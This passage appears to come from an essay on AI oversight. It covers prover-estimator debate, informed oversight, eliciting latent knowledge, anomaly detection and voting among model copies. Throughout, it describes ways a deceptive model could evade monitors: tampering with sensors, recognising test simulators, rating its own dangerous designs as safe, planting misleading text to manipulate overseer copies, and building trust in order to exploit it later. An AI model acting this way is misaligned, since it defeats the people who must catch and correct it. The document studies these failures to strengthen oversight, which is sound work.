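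Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. It can still hold that the main claim is false, because it also predicts that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover has to bet against one of these estimates. If it bets that 90% is too low and the human checks the subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover gains nothing because it can't find the error, which is the same reason the honest side lost in an ordinary recursive debate.

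An honest prover does better against a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a low probability to a true claim, it must either give a low probability to some true subclaim or contradict itself. The prover follows the mistake through successive subclaims until the estimator changes its answer or the human checks the final claim. Rewards increase each round, so the last reward outweighs any earlier losses.

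### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of rounds and ρ (rho) a measure of how fragile the argument is, with higher values meaning more fragile. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more fragile than ρ, it can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. This holds for all but a small share of questions, namely those on which these conditions may fail.
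- **Soundness:** against any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Extra computation for the estimator makes the margin η smaller.

With four rounds and ρ = 2, an honest prover can earn at least 1/32, or about 0.031. A prover that is right half the time earns at most about 0.016 plus η, and one that is always wrong earns at most η. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. Soundness holds even if ρ misdescribes the prover's argument, so a fragile argument leads to a refusal rather than a wrong approval.

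The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time.

The 2025 version of the theorem used a definition of fragility that made the main result wrong. Three more researchers found the error, corrected it and joined as authors. The figures here follow their July 2026 revision.

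### Whether arguments about catastrophe are stable enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-*stable* if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer can change with probability at most ρ × ε.

In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, a claim that is true only if ten conditions hold has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each condition can add up to a 10% doubt about the claim. A claim that rests on three safeguards, any one of which is enough, has a ρ of 1.

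Ignoring constant factors, developers must run about ρ^d debates over d rounds to get a useful training signal. For four rounds, that is 256 debates when ρ is 4 and 10,000 when ρ is 10. With ten subclaims at each step, the whole argument also has 10,000 end points, so the protocol saves nothing over random checks when ρ is 10.

Arguments that a design is safe tend to be fragile in this way. "This plant has no dangerous fault" has the same form as "this number has no factors". An argument for either claim divides the possibilities into regions and claims that every region is clear, so one mistake is enough to make the conclusion false. An argument that the plant is dangerous can be much shorter. To show that the pipe will crack, the prover needs three subclaims, about the speed of the pump, the natural frequency of the pipe, and the rigid joint between them. The protocol therefore seems better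 at confirming a danger that somebody has found than at certifying that there is none, but a detector that rejects whatever it cannot verify needs that certification.

Redundant safeguards help. If a plant has three separate ways of stopping a flood, the claim that it won't flood is stable, and including them helps M get its designs approved. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they ask whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. For example, three safeguards that share a power supply may all fail at once. Flood safeguards also don't protect against fires or sabotage, so the argument for the whole plant still depends on a list of hazards and on safeguards that cover each one.

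Some of the fragile steps may not need debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave debate for the less exact ones. For the engineering assistant, such proofs might cover parts of the control software, but not whether the list of hazards is complete.

Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is for methods based on decomposition. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020. She saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a stable argument if they look for independent lines of evidence, which her own debaters may not have done well enough. The other is that somebody may find a protocol for determining when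 debaters could locate a flaw if there were one.

### From the theorem to a detector

Even with stable arguments, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If training succeeds and the theorem's conditions hold, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error that developers choose. With ε at 0.1%, almost 5,000 answers in a million could still be wrong, and those could include every catastrophic output. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best policy from mechanisms that catch a model when it does something bad. The theorem covers only the training method, so it doesn't show that a detector would catch a bad output. The summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 plan for using debate to justify trust in an AI system, similarly claims only that debate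 and continued training would make a model's aims good enough in low-stakes settings, where developers have time to correct mistakes.

Training also may not find the strategies that the theorem describes. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it does so by constructing one from the correct answers, which nobody could compute in practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes what it calls the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. The test used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator, with questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final subclaims. The training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information.

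Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn, not just a lack of scale. A test on one very small model can't settle that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability. The result does show that correct incentives alone are not enough, and nobody has yet shown that the protocol works on the kind of question a detector would face.

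The theorem's most troublesome condition for a detector is that the estimator must be able to draw on everything the prover knows, as it could if both were copies of one model. Irving wrote in the discussion of the protocol that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. In a catastrophe detector, the natural prover is M and the natural estimator is the trusted model, which is weaker than M.

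## Whether the overseer can learn what the model knows

The need to share the prover's knowledge arises in some form in every way of judging M, not only in debate, because the danger in an output may depend on a fact that M knows and the output does not show. In this problem, called *informed oversight*, the overseer has to find out everything M knows about how good or bad a proposed action is.

### A capable judge and a hidden fact

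An overseer can be more capable than M and still fail to learn what M knows. Christiano's example is an AI that is supposed to produce original art. The AI could take an obscure painting from an archive of ten million and copy it with a few changes. Copying is easy, but a judge who sees only the copy would have to search the whole archive to find the source, so even a judge far more capable than the AI may give the copy top marks.

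*Informed oversight*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, states the difficulty more formally. A strong judge scores the actions of a weaker agent and wants the agent to do its best by some true measure of value. Training on the score achieves this if the agent cannot predict any errors in it. But while choosing an action, the agent may think of something that the judge does not. For example, an agent asked to fill in a few squares of a Sudoku puzzle might solve the whole puzzle but hand over only those squares. The judge may then have to solve the puzzle too to tell whether they are right.

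Two valves for the water-treatment plant might look equally good to the overseer, even though M can correctly predict that one of them will leak chlorine after a year. The overseer gives both designs the same safety score, so if the leaking valve is slightly cheaper, training M to score well will favour it.

Showing the overseer everything M saw would not be enough. In Christiano's example of an AI that defends a computer against attackers, an overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks innocuous can do enormous damage. Some of M's knowledge is easier to recover. If the art AI looks up pictures while it works, the overseer can read the log, but no such log exists if the AI memorised the painting during training.

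Refusing every action the overseer doesn't understand would rule out many useful ones, and further amplification might not help. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant argued that a larger team might eventually work out why an action works, but by then M could be proposing more sophisticated actions that the larger team can't explain. It is also unclear what accepting only actions the overseer understands would mean, since every action has many consequences and the overseer understands only some of them.

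*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests making up for the overseer's ignorance with larger penalties, an idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment. The overseer needs a method that detects forbidden actions with some probability above zero, and it sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability. To catch plagiarism, it could compare each painting with one picked at random from the archive, which would find the source of a copy one time in ten million. If copying earns the AI one point, a penalty of more than ten million points means that copying lowers its expected score.

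This approach requires no higher a catch rate than ARC does, but it would be very hard to use. On average, the AI would submit ten million copies before it was penalized once in training. A mistaken match would also deduct ten million points from the score of an original painting, so false alarms would have to be much rarer than one in ten million.

### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what an overseer would need to overcome this disadvantage. He calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if, for any computation, a large enough version of the system is better informed than that computation. For a detector, the system would be the amplified team, and the computation would be M or the whole training process that produced M.

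Someone can find out what the team believes by asking it. M might not answer honestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to it. People could take M's answers at face value, or infer its beliefs from its choices, as when a chess program's moves suggest that it expects a line of play to win for black. They could also look at what its behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then in this sense the program knows that 113,327 is prime. The team has to be better informed than M under all of these ways of ascribing beliefs.

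"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact will shift some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano defines it through trust instead. Let E be the expectations of the developers who have to rely on the team, Eₜ the team's expectations, and Eₘ the expectations they ascribe to M. The team *dominates* M if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of expectations,

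E[X | Φ(Eₜ, Eₘ)] = E[Eₜ[X] | Φ(Eₜ, Eₘ)].

This means the developers still go by the team's estimate of X, whatever they learn about the opinions of the team and M. Suppose X is 1 if the dam overflows within fifty years and 0 if it doesn't. The team puts the chance at 2%, while M's choices suggest an estimate of 60%. If the developers would still say 2% after seeing both figures, the team meets the condition for this question. If they would move to 30%, they think M's estimate reflects something the team has missed.

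No fixed team could dominate every computation, so a more powerful M needs a larger team. Christiano hopes the team need only be slightly more powerful than M. In one version of this hope, an idealised tree of people with a budget of k × n would dominate a similar tree with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.

### Why matching M's performance is not enough

A team could match M's performance by running M and repeating its answers, without learning how M reached them. Christiano discusses a process that has always made true statements. The team can check this record and conclude that the process is reliable, but that conclusion is wrong if the process tells the truth only to earn trust that it will later exploit. To dominate the process, the team has to know about this plan.

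How hard it is to learn what M knows depends on how M reasons. It is easiest when M makes short deductions from explicit assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. The team can follow the same deductions, see that the assumptions explain past observations well, and come to believe both the assumptions and their consequences. It is harder if M predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom. The team then has to work out which atoms make up Alice and which make up Bob before it can learn anything about them from the simulation.

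Christiano's most difficult example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers, subject to certain constraints, and reading off one entry. The rows and columns correspond to facts about the world but are unlabeled, so the team would have to search for labels under which the constraints make sense. Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably do this, but he called his discussion speculative. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about AI systems that deliberately design new ways of reasoning, because the team could learn from such a system why its new method should work.

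Christiano's example is a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If universality held, the team would know about any backdoor that would really let an attacker take over the computer. It would also know if M chose a design because the team tends to overlook a certain kind of consequence. M therefore couldn't limit itself to catastrophes that it knows the team will always miss, which is the case where a detector gives no signal. M could still fool the team by luck, for example by acting on an assumption that the team finds silly but that turns out to be true, but the developers would have no reason to expect this.

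The definition depends on what the developers would trust, so it also depends on what they know. In the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considered an argument that an AI would look safe to someone who knew little chemistry. He thought people should be pretty happy with such an argument, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have found obvious. That may be acceptable for an ordinary assistant, but not for a detector that has to judge a water-treatment plant. Christiano saw this as a fault in a preliminary definition and expected a better definition to replace it.

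A commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how it is irrational. Christiano replied that he didn't need to find the correct reading of M, because the team has to do better than every reasonable one. Absurd readings are no obstacle, since there is no reason to expect the beliefs they ascribe to M to be accurate. But he left "reasonable" undefined and called it the biggest source of informality in the definition. He also thought that none of his practical proposals, such as letting the team inspect M's training data and internal workings, would be universal without further ideas.

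Google DeepMind adopted a similar goal, *amplified oversight*, in its 2025 safety plan. The goal is oversight as good as a person could provide if they understood all the reasons why an AI produced its output. Read literally, this is narrower than universality. If M knows that a valve will leak but doesn't care, the leak is not one of its reasons for choosing the valve, but a universal team would still know about the leak.

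### What models recognise and what they explain

The overseer's job would be much easier if models always explained the problems they noticed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether they do in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to describe a flaw. In one example, the question was where a story about a quiet king is set, the answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. A single model learned all these tasks together, so it should have had the same knowledge when criticising an answer as when writing one.

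People then looked for as many flaws as they could find in summaries of longer texts. Those who saw eight critiques from the best model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked without critiques. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more major and critical ones. They found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques, and in 78% with them.

The reviewers might have accepted bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided ones. So the reviewers could recognise most good criticisms when the model pointed them out. But even with help they missed more than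 half of the deliberate flaws, in texts of no more than about 3,000 words.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the model could detect flaws that it failed to explain, by comparing its ability to recognise a flawed answer with its ability to explain the flaw to a person. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to recognise them. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

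These 2022 models were trained to imitate critiques written by people, which gave them no evident reason to conceal anything. A deceptive M would have such a reason, so its explanations could leave out much more. The researchers also warned that they had no strong reason to think the improvement with size was a fundamental trend, and they didn't know whether it would hold if models learned both to answer and to critique through reinforcement learning.

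A detector could flag every output that a model rates as flawed, without requiring an explanation. This would recover some of the model's unstated knowledge. But H would have to trust the rating, because there would be no stated flaw to check. That could be reasonable if the rating came from a trusted assistant, but a deceptive M would rate its own dangerous designs as sound.

### The diamond and the sensors

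*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it believes instead of what it predicts a person would think. A solution would give the overseer M's knowledge, so the team would not have to rediscover it.

ARC illustrates the problem with the example of SmartVault, an AI that guards a diamond. Its developers can check its work only through sensors, so they train it to take actions after which the diamond appears to be in the room. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the diamond can disappear while the sensors still show it in place. SmartVault may have predicted that the diamond would be gone, and the developers would like it to report this.

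Suppose they train a *reporter*, a component that reads SmartVault's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for answers that match their own. The table shows how two different reporters would answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that gives SmartVault's belief | Reporter that predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
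| A thief took it and left the sensors alone | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and deceived the sensors | The diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters agree in the first two cases, which people can label correctly. In the third, people believe the camera, so they would give the wrong label. If developers leave such cases out of the training data, nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If they include these cases with the wrong labels, training favours the other reporter.

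ARC considered several training methods that it hoped would produce an honest reporter, and concluded that they would not always do so. A major difficulty was the lack of sophisticated tampering attempts to train on. Developers can stage simple thefts, but the worrying cases are the ones they could not think of or carry out.

The same uncertainty affects the experiments an amplified team runs on M's designs. If the team disconnects a sensor in a simulator and the spillway gates open, the software may be handling the missing signal properly, or M may have written it to recognise the simulator. Both explanations fit the result, and only M has the information to tell which is true.

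ARC's later work on rare events suggests a way to make progress without an honest reporter. Even a skilled thief, or SmartVault itself, might fail to hide the tampering one time in a trillion. Developers could try to estimate the probability of *detectable* tampering and train SmartVault to reduce it. False alarms would then have to be far rarer than one in a trillion, by the earlier arithmetic for detectors. ARC liked this approach partly because the probability that a given detector will fire is a well-defined mathematical quantity, whereas ELK involves an informal concept, such as "diamond".

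### Looking safe for the wrong reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, ARC's plan for strengthening an imperfect detector, would look inside M for the cause of a reassuring result. Applied to the vault, the idea would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond is in the room and the camera shows it.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of SmartVault's internal workings, of why the camera shows the diamond in those cases.
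3. When SmartVault proposes a new action, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture they expect to see afterwards.
4. If it does not, they flag the action, even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

The overseer would only have to notice that something else was producing the good result, without recognising the harm or understanding the whole plan. This would help most when M is much more capable than the team. But harmless changes can also alter the mechanism. With a new camera, for example, the picture of the diamond reaches the screen by a new route. A useful explanation would have to cover the new camera but exclude a photograph stuck in front of the old one.

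In his 2026 account of ARC's research, Mike Winer described the plan as mostly on hold and without a precise mathematical statement. He wrote that he could not begin to explain how it would work, and he didn't get the sense that any of his colleagues could either. He thought that if it worked, it would solve both deception and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but for now they are trying to explain why models perform well in training.

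Winer describes ARC's broader aim as taking a big, frightening object and breaking it into pieces that cannot conspire. Examining M one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception comes from interactions among many neurons rather than from any single one. Decomposing a design has the same problem when each component is safe but the combination is not. Looking inside M therefore doesn't avoid the problem of decomposition, though it may offer better ways to choose the pieces.

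An overseer who starts after training may also be too late. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical observer could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If M's finished weights hid its reasoning that well, inspecting them would be hopeless. ARC plans to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms. Winer admits that many of these thoughts are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is by a theoretical researcher who spent a little over a year at ARC and became sceptical of the agenda.

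### Whether oversight will keep pace

None of these methods yet lets an overseer reliably read what M knows, so for now the overseer has to work with advice that could be false. Christiano's 2026 warning about untrusted advice is that once people can no longer check an accusation, they would be unable to tell an assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

His estimate of a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down too early covers more than oversight. He divides most current alignment research into work on shaping how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. The methods for preventing malicious behaviour would probably all break down at about the same point, because they rely on people recognising such behaviour. Research on generalisation might still produce a model that doesn't want to deceive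 anyone. Detecting misalignment would alert developers to a problem, but they might have no good way to fix it.

He returned to ARC because he considers its research the most promising backup plan, but he gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. The plan requires that explanations of a network's behaviour be not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, and he thinks this is less likely than not.

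There is also a reasonable case that oversight will keep up. Recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, and in the 2022 experiment the models got better at criticising their own answers faster than those answers became harder to criticise. An amplified team may also be more capable than M and able to see part of M's reasoning. If it can see M planning a particular attack, it can concentrate on that attack instead of defending against every possible one.

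Another argument is that training changes a model gradually, so an amplified version of an earlier model could inspect the current one. If the current model had become too hard to judge, developers could find the last saved version they could still oversee and resume training from there with a correction. When one researcher proposed this, another replied that future training methods might change models in sudden jumps. He also pointed out that training might lead a model towards thoughts that exploit a flaw in the overseer without the model intending an attack. An overseer that learned everything the model knows would still miss this danger, because the model doesn't know about it.

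*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' solutions may also rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. If so, overseers could find fewer errors as the remaining ones became more dangerous, and the work would appear to be improving.

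The evidence that oversight is keeping pace comes mostly from tasks where people can still establish the right answer. Christiano expects oversight to work on those tasks too, so the evidence is little help in predicting when oversight will break down. Some of the 2026 experiments on human-AI teams are less reassuring than the 2022 one, because seeing a model's suggestions made people more likely to accept its mistakes. Developers could test for the breakdown directly by planting a flaw in a design, then having one assistant point to it while another argues equally hard for an invented one. They would record how often reviewers pick the real flaw. If that rate fell towards 50% as the designs became more advanced, the reviewers would be doing little better than guessing.

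## Errors and manipulation inside the team

A team that could learn everything M knows might still reach the wrong verdict, because its members make mistakes. A copy of A can misread a page, and a copy further up the tree can drop a correct warning before it reaches H. The dam example has 781 questions, so there are many chances for both kinds of mistake. M also writes the documents that the team reads, so it may cause some of these mistakes on purpose.

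### How errors travel up the tree

Suppose A has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on each of the 625 end questions, and H flags the design if any copy raises one. A safe design passes only if none of the 625 answers contains a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.999⁶²⁵, or about 54%. H therefore flags about 46% of safe designs. With a fifth level below the top, there would be 3,125 end questions, and H would flag about 96% of safe designs.

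H could avoid many of these false alarms by having the intermediate copies judge each warning before passing it on, but they would also stop some real warnings. Suppose only one end question touches on the danger, and the copy that answers it notices the danger 90% of the time. The warning must get past three levels of copies and then H, and each of these four levels has a 95% chance of taking it seriously. The team then catches the danger with probability 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 73%. If each level also dismisses half of the false alarms it receives, the share of safe designs that H flags falls from 46% to about 4%.

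The dam itself was a harder case, because H needed findings from three branches. If each finding had an independent 73% chance of getting through, all three would get through about 39% of the time.

### Asking several copies

In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*, which aims to combine several agents that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often. In the simplest version, three copies of A answer each end question separately and the majority decides. A false alarm then requires two copies to err on the same question. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Over 625 questions, H would flag about 0.2% of safe designs instead of 46%.

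Voting works much less well if the copies make the same errors. Suppose a tenth of A's false alarms come from something that misleads every copy, such as an ambiguous sentence in the design. These errors affect 0.01% of end questions, and voting cannot remove them. They alone would make H flag 1 − 0.9999⁶²⁵, or about 6%, of safe designs.

| Copies answering each end question | Safe designs flagged if all errors are independent | Safe designs flagged if every copy shares a tenth of the errors |
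|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 5 | 1 in 160,000 | 6% |
| 9 | 1 in 13 billion | 6% |

Nine independent copies would make false alarms rare enough even for testing M before deployment, but if the copies share errors, nine thousand would not be enough. If all copies also share a tenth of their misses, extra votes can raise the catch rate from 73% to at most 97%.

Majority voting also lowers the catch rate of a weak detector. If each copy recognises a subtle danger only 1% of the time, at least two out of three will recognise it 0.03% of the time. The one-in-a-million catch rate that an ARC researcher thought sufficient would fall to three in a trillion. H could instead act on a warning from any one copy, which would roughly triple a low catch rate but also triple the false alarms.

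Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano pointed out that this relies on the working computers agreeing on one correct answer. He imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents cannot recognise each other's good answers, no vote can bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%. In his version, three agents therefore discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of.

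Voting suits questions with one right answer, such as whether the program treats a missing signal as zero. But a question can be divided into subquestions in many acceptable ways, and if all the copies overlook vibration, voting will not add it to the list. Christiano also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A malicious member much more capable than the others could persuade them, or steer them towards whichever proposal was more likely to fail.

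When the loop repeats, voting has to remove errors faster than the tree multiplies them. Suppose the next model has the same error rate on each end question as the last team had on whole designs. Voting among three copies then turns an error rate of p into about 1,875p², which is lower than p only if p is below one in 1,875, or about 0.05%. A starting rate of 0.1% would grow to 0.19% after one round and 0.66% after two, while a starting rate of 0.01% would fall to 0.002% after one. The real threshold is probably higher, because end questions are easier than whole designs, but the loop can only correct itself if A is already very reliable.

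In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a voting scheme with older OpenAI models. One model wrote an answer, six copies of a checker voted on it, and the program asked for a new answer unless at least four approved. In one task, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the model gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. With voting, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the other task, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 22% of its replies to a user who was trying to trick it, and voting cut this to 3.2%.

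Watts and Sokol estimated from the checkers' average accuracy that a larger vote could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 41 to 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But some bad answers win more approval than others, and those are the ones that survive. Allowing for this raised the estimate to 109 times the cost in one task and 160 times in the other. Even these estimates come from samples of 50 to 100 answers, which would probably not include a rare bad answer that convinces every checker.

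The method's mathematical guarantee also requires that at least one safe answer win more approval than every unsafe one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can be certain of this when the number of possible answers is enormous. In a catastrophe detector, M writes the answers, and a deceptive M would have a reason to look for an unsafe answer that wins more approval than every safe one.

### How often models make the same mistakes

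Answers from copies of one model differ only through random sampling, so the copies probably share many errors. Developers could use models from several companies instead, but this helps only if the models fail on different questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong.

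Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A trusted assistant could likewise approve a mistake in M's design that it would have made itself, even if M wasn't trying to mislead it.

The similarity affects graders' judgement more generally, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how similar two models are by the formula

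κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. The formula uses the probability each model gives to every option, so κ also reflects differences in confidence.

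Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. A correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

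Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for iterated amplification because each round replaces the assistants with more capable ones. The study found this correlation in multiple-choice tests and didn't establish its cause. If the trend continues, voting will become less useful as M becomes harder to judge.

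Several models may be little better than one, as forecasting shows. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of c, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. Averaging three forecasts would therefore cut the variance by 67% if the errors were independent, by 53% for people with a correlation of 0.2, and by only 15% for models with a correlation of 0.77. Adding more models with that same correlation could never cut it by more than 23%.

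Developers may be able to pick models that fail more independently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the patterns in the writing of 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. They also checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers in ten unrelated sets of tests. The pairs with the most different patterns still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce agreement in this way. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team chosen by their method would make fewer errors.

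These studies do not measure the share of false alarms that every copy would raise on a design like the dam. The figure of a tenth was an assumption and may be too low for copies of a single model. If the share were half, H would flag about 27% of safe designs, however many copies voted.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

M can benefit from errors the copies already share, and it can also try to cause new ones. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. His example is a clever argument that persuades one member of a group to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of that member read the argument, all ten will sabotage the work, so asking more copies does not help.

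A large tree gives M many chances to manipulate the copies. M wrote the passages behind all 625 end questions, and it needs to mislead only the copy whose answer would reveal the danger. The copy above then reads the misled copy's answer, so the manipulation could also spread upwards. M could reach many copies at once by repeating the same text throughout the design.

Christiano called the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members *security amplification*. He hoped to solve it by dividing every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. This requires a measure of simplicity. He imagined choosing questions at random by some sensible procedure, and defined the complexity of a question Q as

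k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the chance that the procedure produces Q. A question that comes up often is simple, and one that almost never comes up is complex. The hope is that the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs. The group can then break a complex attack into harmless pieces, and only an even more complex attack could succeed.

Dividing a question produces simpler pieces if each piece could have come from many different questions. "What does the program do with a missing value?" could be about software for a dam, an aircraft or a payroll. Christiano calculated that splitting a question into five subquestions makes it simpler if nobody who sees one subquestion has more than a one-in-ten chance of guessing the original. He expected to need a better definition of complexity than the one he used, but it shows how developers might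 test whether simple questions are safe.

A person writing one question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 test questions in a year, and ten people could produce two million. Christiano guessed that people trying to cause trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random selection would, so testers could check whether a hundred million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attacks and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he was unsure where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

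### Showing each copy only a small piece

A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only messages from a limited set of this kind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* can read a long passage and use everything in it. The dam team is high-bandwidth, because its copies may read several pages for a single end question.

A low-bandwidth overseer can handle only very short inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Ordinary questions are much more predictable than arbitrary strings of words, so the overseer could probably handle a short sentence, but not a page of engineering text.

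*Meta-execution* is Christiano's method for handling a large input through small messages. It relies on pointers like those in the dam tree, which a copy can pass on without reading what lies behind them. Suppose M's manual and its software disagree about when the gates open. The team could discover this as follows:

1. One copy receives the question "Do [1] and [2] give the same opening level?", where [1] and [2] are pointers to the manual and the code.
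2. It asks a second copy what level [1] gives. That copy passes the question down until another copy reads the relevant number, and the answer comes back as 25 metres.
3. It asks a third copy the same question about [2], and the answer comes back as 28 metres.
4. It replies that the levels differ.

The copy that compares the levels has read neither document, so a misleading paragraph in the manual cannot affect it directly. The same method might protect a copy that goes wrong when it sees a certain phrase, because different copies could process the words separately. A persuasive but false argument is harder to defend against, since somebody eventually has to decide whether its conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that copies could judge the form of each step without taking in the whole argument, but he could not rule out an argument that stayed convincing at every level of analysis.

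He later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Even if it did work, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it had made a system more secure. It was also meant to remove only the weaknesses that came from people, so any that A had acquired in training would remain.

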